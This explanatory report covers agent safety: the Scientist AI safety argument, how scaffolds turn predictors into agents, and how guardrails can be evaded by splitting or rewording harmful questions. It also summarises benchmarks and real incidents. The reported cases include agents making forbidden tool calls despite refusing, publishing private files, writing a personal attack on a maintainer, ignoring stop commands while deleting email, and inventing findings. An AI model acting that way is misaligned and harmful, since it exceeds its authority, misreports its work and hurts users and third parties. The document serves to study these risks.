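Nobody knows the real values of *C*<sub>bad</sub> and *R*<sub>shell</sub>, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. They expect *R*<sub>shell</sub> to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100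 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

The authors offered this figure only to give a sense of scale. It assumes that mistakes are independent, which the theorem does not. The assumption matters a great deal because mistakes often have a common cause. If one predictor in 100 had wrongly learned that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, that error might account for most of the 10,000 misjudgments, and the dangerous share could be close to 1 in 100. The authors would expect such an error to clash with other evidence and raise the loss, but they conceded that their argument for why dangerous predictors are rare could fail if training barely penalised the relevant mistakes.

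Testing the claim is also difficult. A random network almost never predicts well, so generating random networks reveals very little about the share of accurate predictors that are dangerous. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute a claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small, but finding none would not prove it. The paper also has a weaker result that does not need the assumption about *C*<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computation, the Predictor's answers approach the ideal ones, and it is then safe if a guardrail using the ideal answers would be safe. This result does not show that the predictors produced earlier in training are safe.

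Even if both quantities are tiny, the theorem covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. The paper explicitly excludes "misuse by humans who intentionally deploy an honest SAI Predictor in harmful ways" (SAI stands for Scientist AI) and "the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the SAI Predictor". It also excludes uncoordinated honest mistakes, questions designed to defeat the guardrail, and interactions among several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, also excludes misuse and agentic systems built on the Predictor. A proof that the Predictor has no goals would therefore leave open what happens when someone puts it in a loop.

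### Turning a predictor into an agent

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and a scaffold carries out the answers. Including new observations in the questions could make the system aware of its situation.

Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions. The authors regarded this as a safeguard because an agent needs a lasting record of its goal. But a scaffold can keep that record instead, as AutoGPT's did.

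The user does not even have to ask about agents. Suppose a concert organiser wants a full hall on 10 May and has a predictor that only estimates probabilities. She could write this program:

```
goal = "the hall is full on 10 May"
repeat 50 times:
    situation = what has happened so far
    actions   = 20 things the program could do next
    for each action:
        chance = predictor(goal, given situation and action)
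    do the action with the highest chance
```

In the first step, the predictor might give a 31 per cent chance of a full hall if the program buys an advertisement, 34 per cent if it emails past customers and 42 per cent if it cuts the ticket price. The program cuts the price, records the sales that follow and gets predictions for another 20 actions. Over 50 steps, it uses 1,000 predictions. There are 20<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>65</sup>, possible sequences of actions, but the program does not need to list them, because each prediction already estimates the chance of a full hall.

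The 20 actions could come from a fixed menu or from an ordinary language model. That model would not have to be very good, since it would only need to include a sensible option among the 20.

The chance of a full hall also depends on what happens after the action, so each question needs an assumption about the later steps, such as that the organiser will carry on as concert organisers usually do. If the predictions are accurate and the usual action is always among the 20, picking the action with the highest predicted chance at each step does at least as well as usual practice, and normally better. The program can therefore outperform the people whose behaviour is in the predictor's data.

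A rival who wanted the concert to fail could use the same program after changing "highest" to "lowest" in the last line. The predictor would still answer any given question the same way. In the 2025 paper, having a goal means favouring an outcome over its alternatives, such as its opposite. Here that preference is entirely in the program.

The program also changes the effect of the predictor's mistakes. Suppose all 20 actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 20 estimates will then be about 9 points too high on average. None of the errors is deliberate, but the program keeps acting on the ones that make an action look better than it is. The safety theorem does not cover uncoordinated mistakes, and a scaffold can turn them into a consistent bias.

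### Whether it matters where the goal is

The chess example in the 2025 paper also supports an objection to sharply separating agents from predictors. Someone could train a classifier only to estimate a player's chance of winning after each legal move. By the paper's definition, this classifier has no goals. A few lines of code that always play the highest-rated move would make it a chess player, perhaps a strong one, without changing the network, and an opponent could not tell it from a program that prefers winning.

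LawZero accepts that a system can be an agent even if the Predictor inside it is not, but argues that the location of the goal affects how dangerous the agent is. People can read, change or delete a goal written in the scaffold's code, but they cannot easily read one that training has left in a network's weights. A network with such a goal may select all its answers to serve that goal, including its answers about whether it is safe. The Predictor's answers would not depend on what anyone planned to do with them, so the organiser could ask whether her program's next step is likely to break the law and expect an honest estimate.

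This is a good reply to the worry that a model will deceive its users, but it helps less with other dangers. LawZero can require audits of its own scaffolds, but outsiders who build scaffolds can choose not to have them audited. A goal can also be explicit and still be terrible, as when one user told AutoGPT to destroy humanity.

A program with a harmless goal may still pursue it by harmful means. The most effective way to fill the hall may be to announce a famous guest who is not coming. An auditor reading the program would find only the goal of filling the hall, because the plan comes from the model's predictions. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that if people ask a Scientist AI for plans, the risks of instrumental goals could return even without a reward function. Instrumental goals are intermediate aims, such as acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, that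 help with almost any final goal.

The essay *Tools want to become agents* applies this reasoning to the AI itself. When a user asks for the best plan, the AI doing the planning is one of the most powerful resources available, so for many goals the best plan may be to turn that AI into an agent. A reader objected that a tool would not do this if it were told to complete one finite task and stop. Another participant replied that the tool could still suggest such a plan before stopping.

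The argument applies to the concert program too. One of its 20 actions might be to let the program spend the advertising budget without approval. If that would make a full hall more likely, an accurate predictor must give it a high score. The program would then gain power over the budget even though nothing in the network favours gaining power.

### Why people would build the agent anyway

Even if LawZero offered the Predictor only as a question-answering service, some customers would still gain by connecting it to a loop. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains part of the reason with Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only one part of it gets faster. If human oversight takes half of a trading system's decision time, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

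The effect is larger in the concert program. Suppose the 20 predictions for each step together take two seconds, and a person needs two minutes to approve the chosen action. The 50 steps then take about an hour and 42 minutes with approval and less than two minutes without it. Making the predictor ten times faster would save only 90 seconds, so a customer in a hurry will first consider removing the approvals.

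People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which each player is a human with a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. As the programs improved, players let them choose more of the moves, and from around 2007 players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake.

Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools. The methods that learn which action to take can also learn which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. An agent can always choose not to act, so in principle it can do whatever a tool can do and more.

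In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues answered a similar objection by arguing that a system can search, query databases and run code without a goal-directed predictor, because the scaffold can perform these actions under explicit rules. If training is used to choose among tools, each choice should be judged only by whether it improves the Predictor's accuracy. This could recover some of the advantages that Branwen attributed to agents. Bengio and colleagues did not dispute that people will want agents, and they left the design of full agents to later work. That same month, LawZero announced that it was researching agentic extensions.

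A different reply is that some valuable work does not need an agent. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues described a research cycle in which the AI proposes the experiments most likely to show which of several theories is right. Humans choose which experiments to run and carry them out, and the results go into the next set of data. By Branwen's own reasoning, removing the human would gain little here. If an experiment takes four weeks and approving it takes an hour, skipping the approval saves less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The case for agents is much stronger in trading or online sales, where checking takes longer than acting.

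Branwen's claim that agents can do at least as well as tools also assumes, as he acknowledged, that the agent has enough data to learn when to leave things alone. The claim is about performance, and a customer who would have to pay for a rare disaster might still prefer the slower tool. Branwen accepted that regulation and fear of such disasters could delay the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain. The leading developers' move from chatbots to agents since 2023 fits his argument.

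Bengio did not expect good designs to prevail by themselves either. In his 2023 essay, he raised the possibility of banning powerful autonomous AI unless its makers could prove it safe, and warned that some people would build unsafe systems for profit or military advantage. The 2025 paper considers eventually building a safe superintelligent agent, partly because people might need one for defence if hostile actors turned a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent.

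### Limits on what users may ask

Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that access to Scientist AI would need restrictions, but they were optimistic that two rules might be enough for a public version. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the form used for established facts in the training data, and could not ask how agents would behave. Their example of a forbidden question is what an expert chemist in the user's position would do to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out such questions, along with any likely to cause significant harm.

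The second rule blocks the method from the 2025 paper, in which the user asks what an agent would do. The concert program instead uses statements about the world, such as "If the ticket price falls to €15 on 3 May, the hall will be full on 10 May", which are either true or false and can be put in fact mode. The filter could reject this statement because ticket buyers are agents too. But it would then also have to reject one of the authors' own examples of a useful question, whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions, since the answer depends on how people respond to the policy. A rule broad enough to stop the loop would therefore also remove much of what makes the system useful.

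The guardrail works the same way for every form of question. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate the chance of harm if the user receives the answer and the chance if the user receives nothing. It converts both to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. If the answer raises the log-odds of harm by a threshold amount or more, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

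LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, but it also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 per cent (a figure added here for illustration), answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42 (a rise of 3.7 in log-odds). At any sensible threshold, the user would get "noprediction" instead.

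This check screens for harm, so it would let the concert program run. The designers could instead set the guardrail to prevent the creation of an agent, but it would then have to determine from the questions whether a person or a program was asking. Providers of commercial APIs face the same difficulty when they monitor for automated use.

A harmful goal is harder to recognize when someone divides it into innocent-looking questions. For example, a program trying to put a rival restaurant out of business could ask a model how often a certain supplier delivers late after receiving a large order, how many bookings a restaurant loses after a one-star review, and how soon an inspection usually follows a complaint. A journalist or the restaurant's own manager could ask the same questions. The program then combines the answers and acts on them.

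Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of the harm by 0.01 or more, and each answer the program gets raises it by 0.005, so every answer passes. If the increases simply add up, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by almost 150. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the plan succeeds becomes about 1.5 per cent. These numbers are again invented, but Bengio and colleagues wrote that many acceptable answers could combine into a larger effect, and that the safety argument depends on assuming or verifying that the total stays within its limit.

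They suggested giving the whole deployment a risk budget. With a budget of 0.5, the program would get 100 such answers before the guardrail stopped it. The guardrail would need a record of earlier questions, which the scaffold would have to supply because the Predictor has no memory. The record could be quite effective when a plan requires every piece of information, because the last missing piece raises the risk far more than the first did, and a guardrail with access to the record may withhold it.

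It is hard to decide which questions belong together. If the budget resets for each session or account, the user can get a new budget by opening another session or account. If it never resets, the small risks from ordinary customers' questions could eventually use it up. The user can also ask a search engine or a different model some of the questions, and those would never enter the record.

A program can also try to get past the guardrail by rewording a question. If the guardrail wrongly passed each wording of a harmful question with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, a program that tried 1,000 wordings would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A strong Predictor might make fewer such errors, and its errors on similar wordings would probably be related. Either would lower that chance. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues required the guardrail to be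 at least as capable as the AI it checks, and proposed using extra computation to detect attacks while the system runs. The July 2026 safety argument leaves adversarial questions to future work.

All of these limits are in software that LawZero would place between the user and the Predictor, so anyone who obtained the Predictor's weights could run it without the limits. The 2025 paper argues that technical measures alone could not deal with misuse or with users who turn Scientist AI into an agent, and it also calls for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

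## Whether safety training holds inside a scaffold

The main protection in a commercial chat model is in the model itself, whereas LawZero's limits are in the surrounding software. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, typically by comparing pairs of answers to a short prompt and adjusting the weights to favour the better one. The model keeps this tendency to refuse inside an outsider's scaffold, but it may refuse less reliably there. A model that refuses to reveal a patient's records in a chat might still issue a tool call that retrieves them as step 14 of a longer job.

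### Why answers may not predict actions

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argued that using such tests to judge agents assumes that a model's answers match how it behaves in real situations inside a scaffold. They called this assumption scaffold-generalization and doubted it because the two cases differ in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing.

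They illustrated the difference in inputs with an invented test in which a model is told that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent actually working at that company would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip, a cheerful email about an upgrade and a file on how to install it. The agent would have to work out for itself that the upgrade means replacement and that copying is possible, and the moral question might never come up.

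The outputs differ because a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers, whereas an agent makes a long series of tool calls, each of which may look harmless. The interactions differ because an agent sees the result of each action and adapts, so one answer can't show what it will do after hitting an obstacle. Finally, a scaffold changes the model's internal processing by prompting it to plan and giving it a memory. This last difference can also make a model safer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cited work in which training models to reason about written safety rules before answering made them more resistant to harmful requests.

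They applied the same argument to safety training, since it too consists mostly of short exchanges without a scaffold. Training a model inside one scaffold may not be enough, because outsiders will put it in other scaffolds. They cited an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They called the evidence preliminary and said experiments would have to settle whether scaffold-generalization is true.

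### The same questions with and without a scaffold

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran the largest controlled comparison, with 60,112 scored evaluations. He gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first was a simple ReAct loop. In the second, a multi-agent scaffold, the same model criticised its first answer in a separate call and could then revise it. In the third, a map-reduce scaffold, the model split each question into parts, answered them in separate calls and combined the results.

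Four benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed) and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones). On average, models gave the safe answer 75.9 per cent of the time when used directly, 75.1 per cent with ReAct and 75.0 per cent with the multi-agent scaffold. Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within 2 percentage points as equivalent, and both scaffolds were within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, to 68.6 per cent, which is one extra failure in every 14 questions.

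| Model | Direct use | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The last three columns show the change in percentage points. Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy.

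Much of the harm from map-reduce came from lost information. Three of the four benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and when a model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of the options in half of the texts that entered the first step, but in only 8 of the 423 that reached the calls answering the parts. Those calls answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options they had never received. When Gringras added the options to every call, on a sample of 200 questions, four of five models regained 40 to 91 per cent of what they had lost, while Llama 4 regained nothing.

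This led him to test the question format alone. He gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of answers that resisted sycophancy rose from 33.7 per cent in multiple-choice form to 53.3 per cent in open-ended form, and the safe share on the bias questions rose from 94.3 to 99.2 per cent. Scoring may explain some of the difference, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Even so, rewriting the questions changed safety scores by 5 to 20 points, far more than adding ReAct or a critic did on average. In the main study, the choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1 per cent of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold for 0.5 per cent. A multiple-choice score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles open-ended work, with or without a scaffold.

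The small average effect of scaffolds also hides large changes in individual models that cancel out. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent on resisting sycophancy, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent on the same questions. The average over five models barely changed. Opus may have done worse because it often copied the user's politics or opinions into the parts it wrote. It resisted sycophancy on 18.7 per cent of the questions where it copied them and 46.0 per cent of the others, but the others may have been easier.

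The multi-agent scaffold's average also obscures uneven results. Its critic looked for bias, among other faults, which made models more cautious. They were slightly more likely to recognise when a passage did not contain the answer, but their accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent when the passage did contain it.

None of these benchmarks gave a model a harmful task to carry out. The closest was a set of 125 harmful requests in the over-refusal benchmark, of which Llama 4 refused 94.4 per cent when used directly and 83.2 per cent under map-reduce. The ReAct scaffold had only a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt, and models used these tools in about a quarter of runs. The scaffold changed how the models reasoned, but they were still only answering questions. Its small effect is therefore compatible with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument, which is mainly about agents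 that act.

### Harmful tasks

The first widely used benchmarks of harmful behaviour by agents date from 2024. AgentHarm gives a model simulated tools and an openly malicious task. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), another model rates how much of the task the agent completed, from 0 to 1, and a separate check looks for a refusal anywhere in the run. The benchmark needs both measures because an agent may refuse only after using several tools, or may fail through incompetence without refusing. The AgentHarm paper reported that leading models were surprisingly willing to comply. On Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 test cases, none of 16 models scored above 60 per cent. These results describe the models of that time, and newer studies have tested more recent ones.

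Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, made the most direct comparison. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first without a scaffold and then through five scaffolds that other researchers had built for scientific work. The model and the wording of the request stayed the same. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if GPT-5.5 rated any of the answers harmful. The table shows the change in the failure rate, in percentage points, with each scaffold.

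| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 failed on 1 of 50 requests without a scaffold and on 36 of 50 inside DrugAgent. STELLA made no difference, so a scaffold does not by itself remove a model's refusals. The effect shrank in the later models, and GPT-6-Luna showed no increase in failures for these plainly worded requests. This is encouraging, but it comes from 50 requests in one field, and no chemist checked whether the answers would have worked. Lee and colleagues did not determine which part of each scaffold caused the change.

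To test whether models' actions match their words, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched requests, once as ordinary chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10 and 52 per cent of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Command R 7B, which rarely used tools, had the lowest figure. It made a tool call on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The versions with tools also mentioned the tools by name, so wording may explain part of the difference.

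A model can refuse a request and still make a forbidden tool call in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 with simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. When the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a user's request) encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had already made a forbidden call in 79 per cent of the runs that ended with a refusal, compared with 7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reviewer who read only the final messages would have counted all of these runs as safe. Most of the requests were worded to get past refusals, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer such cases.

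Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did best overall. With a neutral system prompt, it made no forbidden call in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 per cent for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira attributed most of this lead to Claude often making no tool calls at all. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 per cent. This comparison may underrate Claude, because it excludes runs with no tool calls, and making none is often the right response to a forbidden request.

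### Harm in the course of ordinary work

An agent can also do damage during a legitimate job. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 212 programming tasks that each contain a hazard, such as an instruction to expose private data. The harmful step comes either from the user's request or from a file the agent has to read. Programs check what happened, for instance whether a planted password reached an outside server. Each task has a harmless version, and an agent's safety score covers only tasks whose harmless version it completed in all four attempts, so an agent can't score well just by being incompetent.

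Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, caused harm at least once in four attempts on 20.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 52.8 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4 per cent of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and on 77.0 per cent in OpenAI's Codex, although it completed 96.2 per cent of the harmless versions of the tasks in both.

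Feng and colleagues suggested that a scaffold's instructions can override a model's caution. Codex includes an instruction to keep going until the request is fully dealt with, while Mini-SWE-agent does not. In one Codex run, the user asked the model Kimi K3 to let anyone download a company's internal support files. In its reasoning, the model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited the instruction to work without asking for approval and published the files. In another Codex run, the model interpreted the instruction as applying to the work and not to safety, and stopped.

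The instruction can't fully explain the GLM-5.3 result, though, because eight other models ran in both scaffolds and none of their scores differed by more than about 5 points between the two. The Codex and Claude Code runs had permission checks switched off, so their figures probably overstate the harm that users with stricter settings would see.

In some cases there is no harmful request to refuse. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents did something their user had not authorised in 19.2 per cent of assigned tasks, and that more reasoning did not consistently help. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training is the wrong method for such cases. A model can learn to recognise instructions for a weapon because they are harmful whoever reads them, but deleting a folder is harmful only if the user did not want it deleted, and the text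 the model receives may not show whether they did. The paper concludes that training cannot make actions safe, and that software outside the model has to restrict each agent to the permissions its task needs.

This is a good explanation of why agents exceed their authority, but the conclusion is too sweeping. Opus 4.8 caused harm on far fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold, and GPT-6-Luna kept refusing openly harmful requests in scaffolds where GPT-5.2 often complied. Changes to the models evidently matter, even if they don't let an agent know which folders its user wants to keep.

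### How much the choice of scaffold matters

Gringras found an average change of less than one point for ReAct, while Lee and colleagues found a change of 70 points for one combination of model and scaffold. The difference may reflect their methods. Gringras measured answers to questionnaires and averaged over six models, and Lee and colleagues tested openly harmful requests in scaffolds built for specialist work. Both found that the effect depends on the particular pairing of model and scaffold.

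Studies that compare commonly used scaffolds disagree more directly. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that agents built with general frameworks went ahead with about 95 per cent or more of the study's tasks, regardless of how much safety training the underlying model had, whereas Claude models operating a computer without such a framework refused far more often. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed more tasks in Codex than in another scaffold, OpenClaw, but scored lower on safety because it took many more actions. Yet *ClawsBench* (2026) found differences of 3 points or less in unsafe actions between OpenClaw and either Codex or Claude Code. The researchers had added their own instructions and tool guidance to every scaffold in that comparison, which may explain why the differences were so small. That would fit the other evidence that a scaffold's instructions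 matter a great deal.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested the effect of instructions by changing only the end of the system prompt. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16 per cent of runs when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, 31 per cent when the prompt was neutral, and 73 per cent when it told the model to check that each action was authorised. A scaffold can therefore strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a scaffold that makes the model assess whether its plan is safe and offers refusal as one of the available actions. With both features, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused more than 90 per cent of the harmful tasks, up from none, and still completed nearly all the harmless ones.

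### Approving a model after testing it bare

Testing a model without a scaffold shows how it responds to plain API requests, which may differ from how it behaves even in the provider's own chat service. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt, because the website adds safety instructions. A scaffold supplies its own system prompt, and its developer may leave such instructions out.

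Testing with one scaffold is better but not enough. If OpenAI had tried GPT-5.2 only in STELLA, it would have seen no change on the chemistry requests. A provider can't test every scaffold customers will write, but it can test several different ones. Gringras recommended including at least one that breaks tasks into parts, and checking how many safety instructions reach each part. Lee and colleagues recommended keeping the bare model as a baseline and repeating the tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change. Customers would have to do much of that work, because the provider does not know when someone has edited a scaffold.

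Some providers already test their models as agents. Anthropic, for example, tests its models for malicious use as coding and computer-use agents. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Training a model to be cautious enough for the scaffold with the weakest safeguards may therefore make it less useful in all the others.

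Whoever runs the tools, usually the customer, can also block forbidden calls before they take effect. When Cartagena and Teixeira did this and removed personal data from the tools' results, the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. But the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data appearing in the model's answer fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

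## Recorded harm from open-ended agents

Most of the safety tests in the previous section used simulated tools, so failures hurt nobody. But agents have done damage outside such tests, and the recorded cases are of three kinds. In misuse, the user has a harmful goal and the agent works towards it. In overreach, the user's goal is ordinary but the agent does harm while pursuing it. In hijacking, an outsider gets someone else's agent to do what the outsider wants, usually by leaving instructions where the agent will read them. A provider can reduce misuse by banning criminals, but this does little about overreach, where the customer has done nothing wrong.

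### ChaosGPT

In early April 2023, within days of AutoGPT's release, someone told a copy of it to destroy humanity and posted the results on YouTube under the name ChaosGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the copy had been modified and used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI.

Futurism reported that ChaosGPT planned to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them and work out how to include them in its long-term plans. It found the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear weapon ever tested. It also tried to recruit a second GPT-3.5 agent, which replied that it stood for peace and refused to help even when ChaosGPT tried to deceive it. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to Destroy Humanity* found that ChaosGPT could do little more than use Google and tweet. It did no known damage, and its owner had published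 everything, so nobody had to discover it.

ChaosGPT was harmless because it had few ways to act and planned badly. The refusals that OpenAI had trained into GPT-3.5 did not keep it harmless, since the same model refused in one conversation and cooperated in another. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* gave a similar assessment that month, but described such agents as a step towards dangerous autonomous AI because they reduced human oversight.

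### Data extortion in the summer of 2025

The first well-documented case of serious misuse came two years later. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, to steal data from organisations in several countries and demand money for not publishing it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, says this potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The ransom demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally higher.

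The criminal used Claude Code as the scaffold instead of writing one. Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions when it starts work, and the criminal used this file to describe preferred methods and to claim that the work was authorised security testing. Claude made many of the decisions within those instructions. It chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim.

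Anthropic banned the accounts, gave technical details to its partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. It did not report how it found the operation, how many victims paid, or how long the criminal had been active before the month it described. The stolen data included medical records, bank details and government credentials, so the people in those records may continue to be harmed whether or not anyone paid.

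Anthropic's accounts differ on how independently Claude worked. Jacob Klein, head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark that OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* repeated. Three months later, the company wrote that humans were "very much still in the loop" in these operations, directing the work. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude took part in every stage while a person gave the orders, but a reader of Klein's remark alone would probably imagine far less human involvement.

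### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic made the later statement to contrast the extortion with a more automated case. In mid-September 2025 it detected an espionage operation it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

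This group did build a scaffold, which connected Claude Code to standard security tools and divided each operation into small tasks for separate copies of Claude. The scaffold also recorded progress, controlled when each stage began and combined the results. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and each copy received a task that looked like routine testing. The harmful purpose was visible only when the tasks were seen together, as with the innocent-looking questions about a rival restaurant.

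People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude extracted and sorted data for two to six hours, and a person took five to twenty minutes to approve what to keep. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second.

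Anthropic estimated from this activity that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This may understate the human share, because the company could see only what passed through Claude and may have missed hours that people spent choosing targets or checking results elsewhere. People had a lot to check, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

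The share of the work a person does also does not measure how much control they have. If an operation takes 1,000 actions and a person must approve five of them, that person does half a per cent of the work but can stop the operation at any of those five points. The campaign was therefore highly automated but not autonomous in the sense of choosing its own victims or proceeding without permission.

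Some security specialists even doubted how much of the attack was automated. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic's report also lacked the technical traces that investigators normally publish to help others look for the same intruders, so outsiders could not check much of it. These doubts concern how well Claude performed and how much people helped, but the pace of the requests is still good evidence that a program was sending them. An agent that does only half of the work can still let a small group attack more targets at once.

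Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. It thinks the group had probably given other teams access to some of the victims' systems by then. Banning an account stops an intruder from using the model but leaves their access to a victim's network in place.

### OpenClaw

In early 2026, OpenClaw popularized agents with broad access to their users' personal accounts and data. It is an open-source scaffold by the programmer Peter Steinberger that runs on the user's computer. The user chooses a model, gives it access to things like email, files and a browser, and sends it instructions through an ordinary messaging app. Its best-known incidents involved users who meant no harm.

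In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the maintainers wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives. Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog.

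The agent's owner later contacted him anonymously and said that nobody had told the agent to write the post or reviewed it before publication. Nobody can verify this. The owner shared the agent's standing instructions, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. The owner also said the agent switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The post damaged one man's reputation and took up his time, but few people could have ordered a researched personal attack so cheaply before.

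In the same month, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It had handled a small test inbox well. Her real inbox was so large that the scaffold had to condense the conversation to fit the model's prompt, and Yue concluded that this had removed her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails and continued when she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to her computer to shut it down. By her account, the cause was the scaffold's memory, since even a model that always obeys instructions can't follow one that is no longer in its prompt.

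Outsiders also exploited OpenClaw's popularity. That February the security company Koi examined all 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public catalogue and identified 341 as malicious, most of them designed to steal passwords or cryptocurrency. The number of users who lost anything is unknown. A malicious add-on can harm users by deceiving them directly, without hijacking the agent.

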